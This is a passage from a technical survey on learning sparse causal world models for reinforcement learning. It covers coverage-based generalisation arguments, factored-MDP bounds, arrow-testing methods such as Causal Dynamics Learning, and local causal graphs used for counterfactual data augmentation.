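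The most important limit is the small number of objects. Five of the eight tasks involve a single connected mechanism, and the other three add one ball or one object to turn. Lange and Kording's claim is about scenes with many separate objects, which these tasks do not represent. If the cheetah, with its 18 state variables, were in a room with ten loose boxes, each described by twelve numbers for its position, orientation and motion, the Jacobian for the states would have $138^2=19{,}044$ entries. While the cheetah and the boxes touched nothing but the floor, only the 1,764 entries within the cheetah or within a single box could differ from zero. At least 90 per cent of the Jacobian would then be zero, even if the cheetah's own block had no zeros. But the cheetah can run into any of the boxes and the boxes can knock into one another, so hardly any of those zeros would be permanent.

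## Why a sparse model should generalise: the argument and its premises

A robot and ten loose boxes can be arranged in far more ways than anyone could record, so a world model of their room will repeatedly have to make predictions for arrangements that were not in its training data. In most of these, only the combination is new. While a box slides freely, its next position depends on its own position and motion, and the training data may include many examples of that position and motion with the other boxes elsewhere.

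The main argument for sparsity starts from the premise that each variable's next value comes from its own mechanism, which depends on a few inputs. A learner can get each mechanism right for the combinations of those inputs that occur in training. If a new full state is made up of such combinations, the learner predicts every variable correctly. A dense model has no such guarantee, because each of its predictions depends on the full state, which is new.

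### Forty entries or ten thousand

Suppose ten cells form a ring, and each is on or off. A cell's next value depends only on its own current value and that of the cell before it, through a fixed, deterministic rule that may differ from cell to cell. A table of one cell's rule has $2^2=4$ entries, so the whole ring needs 40. A learner that lets each cell depend on all ten needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ entries per cell, or 10,240 altogether.

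Suppose the training data contain four states, written from cell 1 to cell 10: 0000000000, 1111111111, 0101010101 and 1010101010. Together they show every cell in all four combinations with its predecessor, so they fill all 40 entries in the sparse model. The state 1100100111 is not in the training data, but the combination at each of its cells is. For example, cell 5 is on and cell 4 is off, as in the fourth training state. The sparse model therefore predicts correctly from this state and from the other 1,019 it has never seen. The dense table has only four entries filled for each cell, and none of them is for this state.

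Without the fourth recording, the sparse model can still predict what happens when only cell 2 is on. When only cell 1 is on, it can predict just eight of the ten cells, because the first three recordings never show cell 1 on with cell 10 off, or cell 1 on with cell 2 off. With three recordings, the model can fully predict what follows 123 of the 1,024 possible states, and with four it can do so for all of them.

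A table is the worst kind of dense model for generalisation because it keeps a separate entry for each state. A neural network doesn't, so it may make correct predictions for a new state based on similar ones. But the training data doesn't guarantee this, since two networks can make the same predictions for every recorded state and different predictions for a new one.

### The coverage argument as a proposition

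Nam and colleagues give the argument a formal version that also applies to continuous states. Let $x=(z,a)$ be the full state and action, and let $u_k$ be the few coordinates of $x$ on which mechanism $k$ depends. $\mathcal C^{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $\mathcal C^{\mathrm{te}}$ are the sets of full combinations that occur in training and in testing, and $\mathcal U_k^{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $\mathcal U_k^{\mathrm{te}}$ are the corresponding sets for $u_k$ alone. The favourable case is

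$$\mathcal C^{\mathrm{te}}\not\subseteq\mathcal C^{\mathrm{tr}}\quad\text{while}\quad \mathcal U_k^{\mathrm{te}}\subseteq\mathcal U_k^{\mathrm{tr}}\ \text{ for every } k.$$

Their Proposition 1 rests on four assumptions:

1. The current state and action are enough to predict the next state, and the dynamics are the same in training and testing.
2. Training has recovered each mechanism on its training inputs, up to an error $\epsilon_{k,r}$. Here $r$ is the regime of interaction, such as free motion or contact, and the model can tell which regime it is in.
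3. Within a regime, each mechanism depends on a small, fixed set of coordinates.
4. Every input that a mechanism receives in testing lies within its training inputs for that regime.

The error of the learned transition $\hat T$ on any test combination then satisfies

$$\big\lVert \hat T(z,a)-T(z,a)\big\rVert_2\le\Big(\sum_k \epsilon_{k,r}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Under the fourth assumption, each mechanism receives a familiar input, so its error is at most $\epsilon_{k,r}$ by the second assumption. The total squared error is the sum of the mechanisms' squared errors, so ten mechanisms that are each accurate to within 0.01 give a total error of at most about 0.032.

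Sparsity makes the fourth assumption easier to meet, but it does not appear in the inequality. The same bound would hold if every mechanism depended on everything, though the fourth assumption would then require the test combinations themselves to have occurred in training. The argument also assumes that the mechanisms have been recovered from recordings, which is the hard part, and Nam and colleagues call the result an illustrative sufficient condition. The bound covers only one step, whereas a planner feeds each prediction back into the model, so small errors can move the predicted state away from familiar inputs.

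One of their tasks shows where the argument should apply. In the training recordings, an expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so whenever the agent is far from the block, it moves towards it. The new task is to steer round the block. For a model that predicts from all the variables at once, moving away from the block is an unfamiliar combination of inputs. But in free motion, the agent's next position depends only on its current position and the command. If the block started in different places, the agent has probably crossed the same spot in many directions, so the recordings should already cover the free motion that the new task requires. The models they tested, though, handled such recombinations unevenly.

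### How much data the structure saves

Reinforcement learning theorists have used the same counting to prove guarantees for agents that must gather their own data. Kearns and Koller, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, designed an algorithm that counts visits to table entries instead of visits to states. An entry becomes "known" after enough visits to make its estimated probability reliable. When the current state involves an unknown entry, the agent takes an action that tests it. Otherwise, it plans with its partial model, either to collect near-optimal reward or to reach an unknown entry. In the ring of cells, each step tests ten entries and there are only forty, so the unknown ones soon run out. Kearns and Koller proved that the learning time grows polynomially with the number of table entries, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. They assumed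 that the agent starts with the graph and a procedure for approximate planning.

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, tightened such bounds, which had contained several high-order terms. They measured regret, the reward that an agent loses over $T$ steps compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. An algorithm that has to work for every decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions will, on some of them, have regret of order at least $\sqrt{SAT}$. When the agent knows the graph, their two algorithms achieve

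$$\tilde O\Big(\Xi\sum_j\sqrt{|\mathcal X[Z_j]|\,|\mathcal S_j|\,T}\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal X[Z_j]|$ is the number of combinations of values that variable $j$'s parents can take, $|\mathcal S_j|$ is the number of values of variable $j$ itself, $\Xi$ measures how well connected the process is, and the tilde hides logarithms. For the ring, leaving aside $\Xi$, constants and actions, the sum is about $28\sqrt T$. Growing the ring to twenty cells doubles this to about $57\sqrt T$, while $\sqrt S$ rises from 32 to 1,024. The saving is in data and not necessarily in computation, because finding the best policy can take exponentially long even when the model is compact.

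Both results concern an agent that keeps exploring the environment in which it will be judged. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) addresses a harder problem, in which the agent practises in a few environments and must then plan for any reward in any environment from an infinite family, without further practice. In the paper's small synthetic experiment, each environment is a person, and the model predicts weight and academic performance from sleep, study, diet, exercise and caffeine. Some links, such as the one from diet to weight, hold for everyone, while others, such as the one from caffeine to weight, hold only for some people. The algorithm finds a causal graph for each training environment, keeps the links common to all of them, and estimates one shared model.

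Mutti and colleagues do not assume that the agent knows the graph, but they assume a good deal else. Someone has supplied the features, and each has at most $Z$ shared parents. The agent can set the state to whatever it likes before each trial. The training environments have no arrows in common except those common to the whole family, and their individual quirks average out. Finally, the shared model's transition probabilities differ from those of any one environment by a total of at most $\lambda$. The number of samples then grows as

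$$\tilde O\big(MH^6 d_S^3 Z^2 n^{5Z+3}/\epsilon^2\big),$$

for $M$ training environments, a planning horizon of $H$ steps, and $d_S$ state features with $n$ possible values each. Because $Z$ is in the exponent, each extra parent multiplies the requirement by more than 32 even when the features are binary.

Their guarantee also contains an error of $2\lambda H^3 d_S n^{2Z+1}$ that more practice in the training environments cannot remove. With ten binary features, two parents each, ten steps and $\lambda=0.01$, this error is 6,400, although the total reward over ten steps cannot exceed 10. The guarantee becomes useful only when $\lambda$ is around one in a million, so it requires mechanisms that hardly change in new environments. Worst-case bounds are usually loose, however, and in the experiment the algorithm came close to the optimal value for an unseen person.

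### Correlations that the data collector creates

A second argument for sparsity concerns inputs that nearly always occurred together in training, whereas the coverage argument concerns inputs that never did. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can open two doors in a room with a clock on the wall. If the robot always practises on door A in the morning, the clock carries information about what door A will do, and a dense model may come to rely on it. The model's prediction for door A can then be wrong at an hour that never occurred in training, even though the door works as it always did. A model that predicts door A only from the door's current state and the robot's action can't make this mistake.

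*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists several sources of such spurious correlations: data collection, networks with more parameters than they need, irrelevant inputs, and hidden causes such as the friction between a robot and the floor. Data collection is a particular problem for world models because the policy that collects the data chooses its actions based on the state, so actions and states become correlated. In the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) warn that agents are especially prone to spurious correlations when they learn from a fixed dataset or see only part of the state.

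A sparsity prior helps with some of these correlations but not all. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every recording and that the next value copies $x_1$. Any prediction $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_1+w_2=1$ fits perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at one half each, so the model predicts 0.5 instead of 1 when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. An L0 penalty would make the learner drop one of the two inputs, but not necessarily the right one, as with the two pucks that always travelled side by side. An L1 penalty does not favour using one input over using both, because all nonnegative weights that sum to 1 receive the same penalty. If the two inputs differ in a few recordings, those recordings are evidence that the next value depends on $x_1$. A dense network trained on noisy data will often still leave some weight on $x_2$, which a sparsity penalty can remove.

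A sparsity prior can even favour a model that ignores its action input. Nam and colleagues show that if an expert's action is a fixed function of the state, $a=\pi(z)$, the predictor

$$\hat T(z,a)=T(z,\pi(z))$$

makes no errors on the expert's recordings. If the expert always heads for the same doorway, its position alone determines its command. A model that predicts the next position from the current position has one parent, whereas the true mechanism has two, so a penalty on parents rewards the model that is useless for planning.

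Nam and colleagues looked for this failure in trained models by holding the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's goal most constrained the expert's behaviour. This low sensitivity is what one would expect of a model that has partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions, though, as they point out, it does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

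### Supplied variables and known regimes

All of these guarantees assume that somebody has supplied the variables, but a model that learns from camera images has no such list. Even with a supplied list, Wang and colleagues have to exclude redundant variables, such as a robot arm's joint angles together with the position of its hand. If a learner tests each variable by leaving it out, the others may always make up for the missing one, so the learner would treat all the redundant variables as unnecessary.

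The next premise is that mechanisms are sparse in the regime that matters. In the simulated robots of the last section, nearly every part of the body affected every other part. The coverage argument still applies when there is some density of this kind, because the savings shrink gradually as parents are added. Ten binary variables need 320 entries if each has five parents and 2,560 if each has eight, which is still only a quarter of the dense total.

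A more serious difficulty is that Proposition 1 assumes the model can identify the current regime. A freely sliding puck's motion depends only on its own state, but to determine that the puck is sliding freely, the model needs the positions of all the other objects, so every object becomes an input again. The model could instead check one pair of objects at a time, and the training data would then need to cover only pairs. This works for simple collisions, but it may fail when the gripper presses puck 1 against puck 2 while puck 2 rests against puck 3, because puck 1's motion then depends on all of them. Nam and colleagues count regime discovery among the problems that sparsity does not solve.

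### Finding the right graph

Kearns and Koller defended assuming a known graph by pointing out that people often understand the qualitative properties of a domain. An engineer, for example, knows which machines on a production line feed which others. When nobody knows the graph, the learner has to find it. Wang and colleagues proved that it is enough to test, for each possible arrow, whether variable $i$ helps to predict the next value of variable $j$ once the action and all the other current variables are known. Their proof requires a fully observed state, next values that are independent of one another given the present, and faithfulness, which means that every real dependence shows up statistically in the data. Data from the expert with a fixed policy violate faithfulness. The command adds no information once the full state is known, so the test would delete it from every mechanism.

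The test also uses some of the data that sparsity was supposed to save. To test a single arrow, the learner must account for all the other variables, as a dense model does, and Yu and colleagues note that this takes more samples as the number of variables grows. If the learner can set the state itself, the number of samples needed to find the graph grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, according to the analysis by Mutti and colleagues. At a 5 per cent risk of error, going from ten state features and two action features to twenty and four raises that number by about a quarter.

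Their algorithm makes this saving by testing each input separately against each output, so it can miss inputs whose effects depend on each other. Suppose a hallway has a lamp with a switch at either end, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. If both switches are set at random, the position of one is independent of whether the lamp is on, so the algorithm would miss the arrows from both switches to the lamp. The test used by Wang and colleagues would find both arrows because it holds the other switch fixed.

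### Stable mechanisms and covered inputs

Proposition 1 allows the agent's goal to change but not the physics. If somebody waxes puck 2, the model of puck 2 is wrong, and the proposition no longer applies to the whole state. But a sparse model's predictions for a distant puck do not depend on puck 2, so they stay right until a collision carries the error to that puck. How much this helps depends on how many mechanisms change at once.

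Coverage is the easiest premise for a user to check, and sparsity doesn't help where coverage is missing. If the gripper has never pushed hard, the model can't learn from its data what a hard push does, even if it has the correct list of parents. Contacts are a common gap, because an agent may never have touched a particular object. One remedy is to share mechanisms between similar objects, as Yu and colleagues do, so that the model also learns about puck 3 from collisions with puck 1. If all the cells in the ring follow the same rule, the 40 entries shrink to four, and a single recording, 0000000110, fills them all. This gain comes from assuming that the cells are alike, which is a separate assumption from sparsity.

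### Why a deleted arrow does lasting harm

If a learner leaves a real arrow out of the graph, more data cannot remove the resulting error, whereas including an unnecessary arrow only increases the amount of data it needs. Suppose that a machine stays up with probability 0.9 when its neighbour is up and 0.5 when its neighbour is down. A learner that has deleted the arrow from the neighbour can store only one probability. If the neighbour is up in half the recordings, that probability is 0.7, and more recordings only make the estimate more precise. If the neighbour is up in 90 per cent of them, it is 0.86, so the machine will seem to follow a new rule whenever its neighbour becomes less reliable. A dense learner can store both probabilities. For a neighbour with no influence, it will estimate nearly the same probability in both cases, provided that the recordings include enough of each.

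Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, put this into a bound. Let $Q^*$ be the best total reward achievable from each state and action, with a reward $t$ steps away discounted by $\gamma^t$. With enough samples, the learner's estimate satisfies

$$\lVert\hat Q-Q^*\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Delta^P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Delta^R.$$

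More samples shrink $\epsilon$ but not $\Delta^P$ and $\Delta^R$, the errors that the simplified structure introduces into the transition probabilities and the rewards. When $\gamma=0.9$, the bound multiplies $\Delta^P$ by 90, so an error of 0.01 in a transition probability can shift the estimated value by 0.9, out of a maximum of 10.

Lu and colleagues delete some arrows on purpose. In their example, a wind farm decides when to charge its battery. Wind power has a weak influence on the next electricity price, and they omit that arrow because a smaller model needs fewer samples. Whether this helps depends on how much data there is. If a parent is on half the time and moves a probability from 0.49 to 0.51, deleting it introduces an error of 0.01 but lets the learner pool all its samples into one estimate. On average, deletion gives the smaller squared error only when there are fewer than about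 2,500 samples.

Rare contacts are a more dangerous case, because the influence is strong but seldom active. If two objects touch once in a thousand steps and ignoring the contact produces an error of 1, the average error rises by only 0.001 per step. Any penalty above 0.001 per arrow then deletes the contact, however many recordings of the same kind the learner has. A spurious arrow from the clock might reduce the training error by 0.005, so no single penalty would keep the contact and remove the clock. Wang and colleagues report this trade-off in an earlier method that penalised the number of inputs. Their own method trains a dense predictor alongside the sparse one and rewards the robot for seeking out situations where the dense predictor does better, since these usually reveal a mistake in the graph.

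## Learning one sparse graph for a whole environment

When the state variables are known and only the arrows between them are missing, the most direct approach is to learn a single graph and use it in every state. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 with Causal Dynamics Learning. Newer methods have improved on its results, but several still use its test for deciding whether an arrow exists.

### Testing one arrow at a time

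Take the robot with two doors and a clock. To find out whether the clock influences door A, the learner predicts door A's next angle twice, once from the action and all the current variables and once from everything except the clock. If hiding the clock makes the prediction no worse, the clock is not a parent. The measure of "worse" is the conditional mutual information,

$$I_{j\to i}=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(s'_i\mid s,a)}{p(s'_i\mid s_{-j},a)}\right],$$

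where $s_{-j}$ is the current state without variable $j$. It is zero when variable $j$ adds nothing to what the other inputs already reveal about the next value of variable $i$. The learner keeps the arrow if its estimate reaches a threshold $\epsilon$.

Testing every pair of variables this way would normally take a separate network for each pair. Wang and colleagues need only one network per predicted variable. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, then keeps the largest number at each position across the lists. To hide the clock, the learner sets every number in the clock's list to minus infinity, so that it never supplies the largest number. During training, the network predicts from all the inputs, from all but one chosen at random, and from the parents found so far. The learner estimates the information on a held-out tenth of the recordings, so patterns that the network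 has merely memorised do not count as influences.

Whether the learner keeps an arrow depends on how often the influence appears in the recordings. The machine in the last section stayed up with probability 0.9 when its neighbour was up and 0.5 when its neighbour was down. If the neighbour is down half the time, knowing its state improves the prediction by about 0.10 in natural-log units, which is above a threshold of 0.02. If the neighbour is down one time in a hundred, the improvement falls to 0.005, and the learner deletes the arrow no matter how many such recordings it has.

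The way the robot explored affected the accuracy of the learned graph. Rewarding it for finding situations where the dense predictor beat the sparse one produced a graph with 90.2 per cent of its entries correct, compared with 89.1 per cent when it chose skills at random and 88.9 per cent when it was rewarded for any large error by the sparse predictor. With that last reward, the robot kept moving a cube whose motion was hard to predict and neglected the other objects.

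### Why one penalty weight struggles

A year earlier, the same group's *Task-Independent Causal State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) learned a switch for each arrow and penalised the number of inputs in use. In theory, this is almost the same rule as a threshold. If the learner measures accuracy by log-likelihood, including an arrow improves the penalised objective only when it raises the average log-likelihood by more than its penalty $\lambda$. With perfect predictors, that gain is the conditional mutual information, so a penalty of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.02 treat a single arrow identically.

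In practice, the penalty acts while the network is still fitting its training data, where chance patterns look useful. The 2022 robot experiments included three markers that drifted at random and touched nothing. Because the markers moved at every step, the network could keep slightly improving its fit by using irrelevant variables to "predict" them. The robot's hand only occasionally ran into a cube fixed to the table, so including the arrow from that cube to the hand improved the fit little. The penalised graphs therefore both contained false arrows and lacked real ones. Changing the penalty's weight would only have traded one error for the other, as in the earlier example of the rare contact and the clock.

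Testing on held-out recordings removes many of the chance patterns, which allows a lower threshold. It doesn't make rare influences any more visible.

### Dropping whole variables

Once the learner has a graph, it can discard variables as well as arrows. Causal Dynamics Learning sorts the variables into three groups. Controllable variables are ones the action can change, directly or through other variables. Action-relevant variables are outside the robot's control but affect something it can control, like an obstacle that might block a door. The third group is everything else, including the clock, and the method drops it.

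In the robot environment, the true graph allows the learner to drop the nine marker coordinates and keep the other fourteen variables. Those fourteen form a state abstraction, a shorter description of the state that a planner can use for many tasks. Such an abstraction fails if a reward depends on a dropped variable, for instance if it drops the time and the robot should open door A only at one o'clock.

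### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues used two main environments. The "chemical" one had ten objects with positions and colours, and the action recoloured one of them. The change spread to other objects within the same step, along a hidden graph. They tried a chain, a "collider" in which nine objects influenced the tenth, and a full graph in which each object influenced all the later ones. The second environment was a simulated robot arm at a table with the three markers, a movable cube, the fixed cube and a cube that moved at random.

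| Environment | Correct entries: test | Correct entries: penalty | Real arrows found: test | Real arrows found: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| Chemical, full | 99.1% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 79.4% |
| Robot arm | 90.2% | 84.4% | 61.2% | 45.9% |

The first two columns make the results look better than they are because most possible arrows are absent. The robot environment has 552 possible arrows, about 135 of them real, judging by the published scores, so a graph with no arrows would get roughly 75 per cent of the entries right. The test found only three-fifths of the real arrows. Most of those it missed were infrequent contacts with the fixed and randomly moving cubes. But 98 per cent of the arrows it reported were real.

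To test predictions in unfamiliar states, the experimenters changed variables that should not matter. They moved the chemical objects and the robot's markers to new positions, then scored the predictions of the other variables. All the models did about equally well in familiar states. The sparse model stayed about as accurate in the altered states, while the accuracy of dense models fell by 60 to 90 per cent in some of the more complex environments.

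The chemical objects' positions normally vary by about 0.01, but the main test replaced them with random values that had a standard deviation of 1,000. One dense model, a graph neural network that passes information between all pairs of objects, still roughly matched the sparse model at a standard deviation of 10 or 100, depending on the hidden graph. The robot result is more convincing because the same dense model did badly at a standard deviation of 1, which is much closer to the markers' normal starting range of half a unit either side of the table's centre along each axis.

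Both tests show that the sparse model ignores irrelevant variables. They don't include new combinations of relevant variables, such as cubes in an unfamiliar arrangement, where sparsity should help most according to the coverage argument.

The experimenters also had a planner use each model to earn rewards. With the sparse model and its abstraction, the robot learned to lift and stack a cube with the least experience, and it earned the most reward in altered states. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks of reaching a point and matching colours. The planner got the sparse model and the shorter state together, so these results do not show how much each one helped.

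### Keeping only what the task needs

Causal Dynamics Learning can keep too little or too much in its state abstraction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it would drop a traffic light from a self-driving car's state because the car can't change the light. For a robot that has to stack one block, it would keep every block the robot could move.

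Causal Bisimulation Modeling also tests which variables affect the reward. It keeps those variables and any others that can influence them through the dynamics. Tasks share the same dynamics graph, so only the reward graph has to be learned for each new task.

They also replaced the predictor with an implicit model, which scores many candidate next values and picks the best. A network that outputs the next value directly tends to smooth over sudden changes, so it may predict that a block starts moving slightly before the gripper reaches it. An implicit model's prediction can jump at the moment of contact. In an environment with several blocks, this change raised the share of correct graph entries from 87.5 to 90.5 per cent. For the task of picking up a block, with the true causes of the reward supplied by the experimenters, the share of variables that the method correctly kept or dropped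 rose much more, from 53.2 to 95.7 per cent. A small change in the graph can have this effect because one false arrow into a relevant variable makes the method keep the variable at the arrow's other end and all of that variable's ancestors.

With 8,192 candidates per variable, the implicit model had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the direct model, but scoring the candidates made it take 28 times as long. The implicit models still tended to miss necessary arrows that were rarely active.

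In the hardest task, a robot had to use an L-shaped tool to pull a block within reach and then put the block in a container. An agent given every variable learned only to grasp the tool in 40,000 episodes, while the agent with the learned abstraction progressed much faster. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues had added forty distracting variables to each environment, twenty that were pure noise and twenty computed from the action, so the size of the gain probably depends on how many such variables there are. The agents learned their policies directly from experience instead of planning with the dynamics model, so the gain comes from hiding irrelevant variables and not from better predictions.

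### One arrow for a whole class

Testing arrows one by one becomes slow in large environments. With $n$ variables there are about $n^2$ possible arrows, and each test processes all $n$ variables, so the work grows as $n^3$. Yu and colleagues' object-oriented method tests arrows between classes instead. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a single test can show whether the position of any enemy affects the health of any marine. In a battle with 66 variables, testing by class took 66 seconds, compared with 716 for Causal Dynamics Learning. In a grid world where a mouse looks for food and avoids monsters, the class-based method recovered the true graph exactly, while the older methods got between 90 and 95 per cent of the entries right.

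They also trained a dense version of their model, which shares parameters within each class but keeps every arrow. This separates the effect of sparsity from the effect of sharing. The table shows the average reward when a planner used each model.

| Task | Causal Dynamics Learning | Shared classes, every arrow | Shared classes, learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 3.9 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Mouse, unfamiliar starting states | 1.8 | 62.2 | 75.1 |
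| StarCraft II, collecting minerals | −9.8 | −4.1 | 3.4 |
| StarCraft II, battle | 217.3 | 269.8 | 266.2 |

Sharing accounts for most of the improvement in the mouse tasks and all of it in the battle. The learned graph made little difference when the mouse started in familiar states and seems to have helped when it started in unfamiliar ones, although the results varied a lot across the five training runs.

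In the mineral task, the training data came from random actions, which collected only a few minerals, so a successful plan leads to states with far fewer minerals than the model had seen. The sparse model did better there, as expected from the coverage argument. In the battle, by contrast, Yu and colleagues suggest that planning for nine marines at once was too hard for the agent to reach states very different from the training data, and that the true graph may have been less sparse.

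The gap between the sparse and dense models looks far larger in prediction scores than in rewards. In unfamiliar mouse states, the average log-likelihood was 11.2 for the sparse model and about minus 1.5 billion for its dense version. A few confident mistakes can produce an average that low, because the log-likelihood penalty for each one is almost unlimited. A planner using the dense model still earned a reward of 62.2.

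### Better data and uncertain graphs

A learner can also use its graph to decide what data to collect next. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, do this with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Their agent learns a first graph, looks for situations where the sparse model implies more control than the dense one, uses the new data to correct the graph, and repeats.

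Better data helps whether arrows are chosen with a test or a penalty. On the full chemical graph, it raised the F1 score, which combines the share of real arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are real, from 0.94 to 0.97 with the test and from 0.85 to 0.93 with the penalty. The penalty with better data therefore scored almost as high as the test with the original data.

The effect on reward is less clear. While learning a task, the agent also received a bonus for visiting states where the dense model predicted better than the sparse one. Without that bonus, its reward in the chemical environments was only comparable to that of Causal Dynamics Learning.

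Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, estimate a probability for each possible arrow instead of learning one fixed graph. They train a dense model and use integrated gradients to estimate how much each input contributes to each output. They turn these contributions into probabilities, and their main model samples a new graph from them for each prediction. Every probability is between 0.02 and 0.98, so the model never permanently excludes a weak but real influence.

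Using a single fixed graph instead reduced performance by 3.2 per cent when balancing a pole and by 5.8 per cent when pushing an object with a robot arm. This supports keeping the uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the arrows are causal. If the dense model relies on the clock, the clock will receive a high probability. Hiding inputs at random is also a common way to make networks more robust, which could explain some of the benefit. Separating this effect from that of the learned probabilities would require a comparison with randomly chosen ones.

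The method outperformed a dense model on a simulated wheeled robot with noisy position estimates. It succeeded in 85.7 per cent of trials on the easier of two routes, against 55.7 per cent for the dense model, and in 27 per cent on the steep route, against 2.8 per cent. Noise can't fully explain the gap, because in a second set of runs on the easier route the dense model succeeded 45 per cent of the time with no noise and 93 per cent with moderate noise, while the sparse model succeeded every time in both conditions.

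### Choosing the threshold

Causal Dynamics Learning uses a threshold instead of a penalty weight. Wang and colleagues present the absence of a penalty weight as an advantage, but Murillo-González and colleagues object that the threshold must be set by hand. The best value differs widely between environments. Cao and colleagues used 0.02 for the chemical environments and 0.002 for the robot arm.

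For the graph scores in the 2022 paper, the experimenters chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score against the true graph. They gave the penalty method the same help, so the comparison was fair, but this is impossible when the true graph is unknown. A user could instead choose the threshold that gives the best predictions on recordings made under different conditions.

One reported score does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real arrow ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. For the collider, the test scored 1.000 and the penalty 0.932. For the robot arm, the penalty scored higher, 0.893 to 0.805, even though the test gave the better graph when each method used its best threshold. The 2022 results show that a well-chosen threshold can beat a well-chosen penalty, but they don't show that testing is generally better at telling real arrows from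 false ones.

### Environments with a graph built in

In slides for the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues state that "Real-world dynamics are usually sparse." Their experiments can't support this, because they chose environments with sparse graphs. The chemical environment runs on a graph that its designers wrote down, and the markers are there to create false correlations. Yu and colleagues likewise inserted false correlations into the mouse world. Such tests are useful for checking whether a method finds a sparse graph when one exists, but they also make a sparse model look more valuable than it would be where irrelevant variables are few or harmless.

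The two StarCraft games are better evidence on this point because their dynamics come from a commercial game that nobody designed around a causal graph. The learned graph helped in one and made no clear difference in the other.

### When any two objects can touch

The 2022 paper also includes an environment where a fixed graph cannot omit any arrows. Five objects of different weights sit on a five-by-five grid, and a heavier object can push a lighter one. A light object against the wall blocks a heavy one, so every object can affect every other. Both the test and the penalty correctly recovered the complete graph, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no advantage over a dense model there. Cao and colleagues' agents learned fastest in this environment too, so at least part of their advantage comes from exploration or the bonus rather than a sparse graph.

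Permanent zeros are rare in most rooms full of movable objects, as they are in this grid and were in the simulated robots described earlier. For the robot among ten loose boxes, a correct fixed graph would keep nearly every arrow between the boxes, so it could not help with new arrangements of the boxes.

A fixed graph can still remove variables that never matter, such as the clock, the markers or a faulty sensor that nothing depends on. The evidence for this benefit is good, since the robot-arm experiments of 2022 and 2024 both found it. The benefit does not require the relevant objects to be independent of one another. The model needs a graph that changes with the state to ignore a box that is across the room now but may be in the way later.

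## Learning which dependencies are active at each moment

A local causal graph contains only the arrows that are active in the current state. On the table with the gripper and three pucks, it has five of the twenty possible arrows while everything is apart. It has seven when puck 1 strikes puck 2, and five again once they separate.

A world model that uses local graphs has to learn two functions. One takes the state and action and returns a table of zeros and ones, $G(s,a)$, in which $G_{ij}=1$ if input $j$ is currently a parent of variable $i$. The other predicts each variable from its current parents,

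$$s'_i=f_i\big(\{x_j: G_{ij}(s,a)=1\}\big),$$

where $x=(s,a)$ lists all the inputs. Recordings show what happened next, but they don't show which arrows were active, so the learner has to infer $G$ from the predictions it makes possible.

### Arrows that cost something only while they are on

Local graphs change how a sparsity penalty affects rare contacts. In the earlier example, the arrow for a contact prevented an error of 1 once in a thousand steps, while the clock's arrow reduced the error by 0.005 at every step. No penalty $\lambda$ on a fixed graph could keep the contact's arrow and also remove the clock's.

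In a local graph, the model can switch the contact arrow on for one step in a thousand. This adds $\lambda/1000$ to the average penalty and reduces the average prediction loss by $1/1000$, so keeping the arrow lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The clock's arrow has to be on at every step to reduce the prediction loss by 0.005, so the model removes it when $\lambda$ is above 0.005. For any $\lambda$ between 0.005 and 1, the model therefore keeps the contact arrow and removes the clock's.

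The calculation assumes that the model can detect a contact when it happens. If contacts are very rare, the model has few examples to learn from.

### Recombining recordings

Pitis, Creager and Garg, who argued in their 2020 paper that fixed graphs are nearly always dense, used local graphs to generate training data, a method they called counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA). Suppose the gripper pushes puck 1 in two recordings, in a different direction each time. Puck 2 slides along the far edge in the first recording and lies still in the second. In both, no active arrow joins puck 2 to the gripper or puck 1. CoDA swaps puck 2's current and next states between the recordings, which gives two new transitions that obey the same physics.

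CoDA must also check that the objects remain separate in the new combination, because the transplanted puck might land in the gripper's path. If every combination passes, a thousand recordings of two separate groups give a million combinations. Training on these gives a dense learner much of the coverage that would otherwise require a sparse model.

A missing arrow harms CoDA more than a false one. If the graph omits a collision between two pucks, CoDA will produce transitions in which a puck changes direction without being hit. A false arrow only merges two groups, which leaves fewer swaps to make.

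In *MoCoDA* (2022), Pitis, Creager and colleagues generated the next states with a learned model instead of copying them from recordings. Groups can therefore share a parent, as when the gripper affects two pucks, and the user can choose which combinations of states to generate.

Both methods need to know the local graph. For objects on a table, a rule based on distance might be enough. Where no such rule was available, the 2020 method trained a transformer and treated each sufficiently large attention weight as an arrow in the graph. But one object's influence on another also depends on the value vector computed from its token, which the network multiplies by the attention weight. A weight of 0.3 has almost no effect if that vector is close to zero, and a weight of 0.02 can matter if the vector is large.

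### Derivatives and a list of graphs

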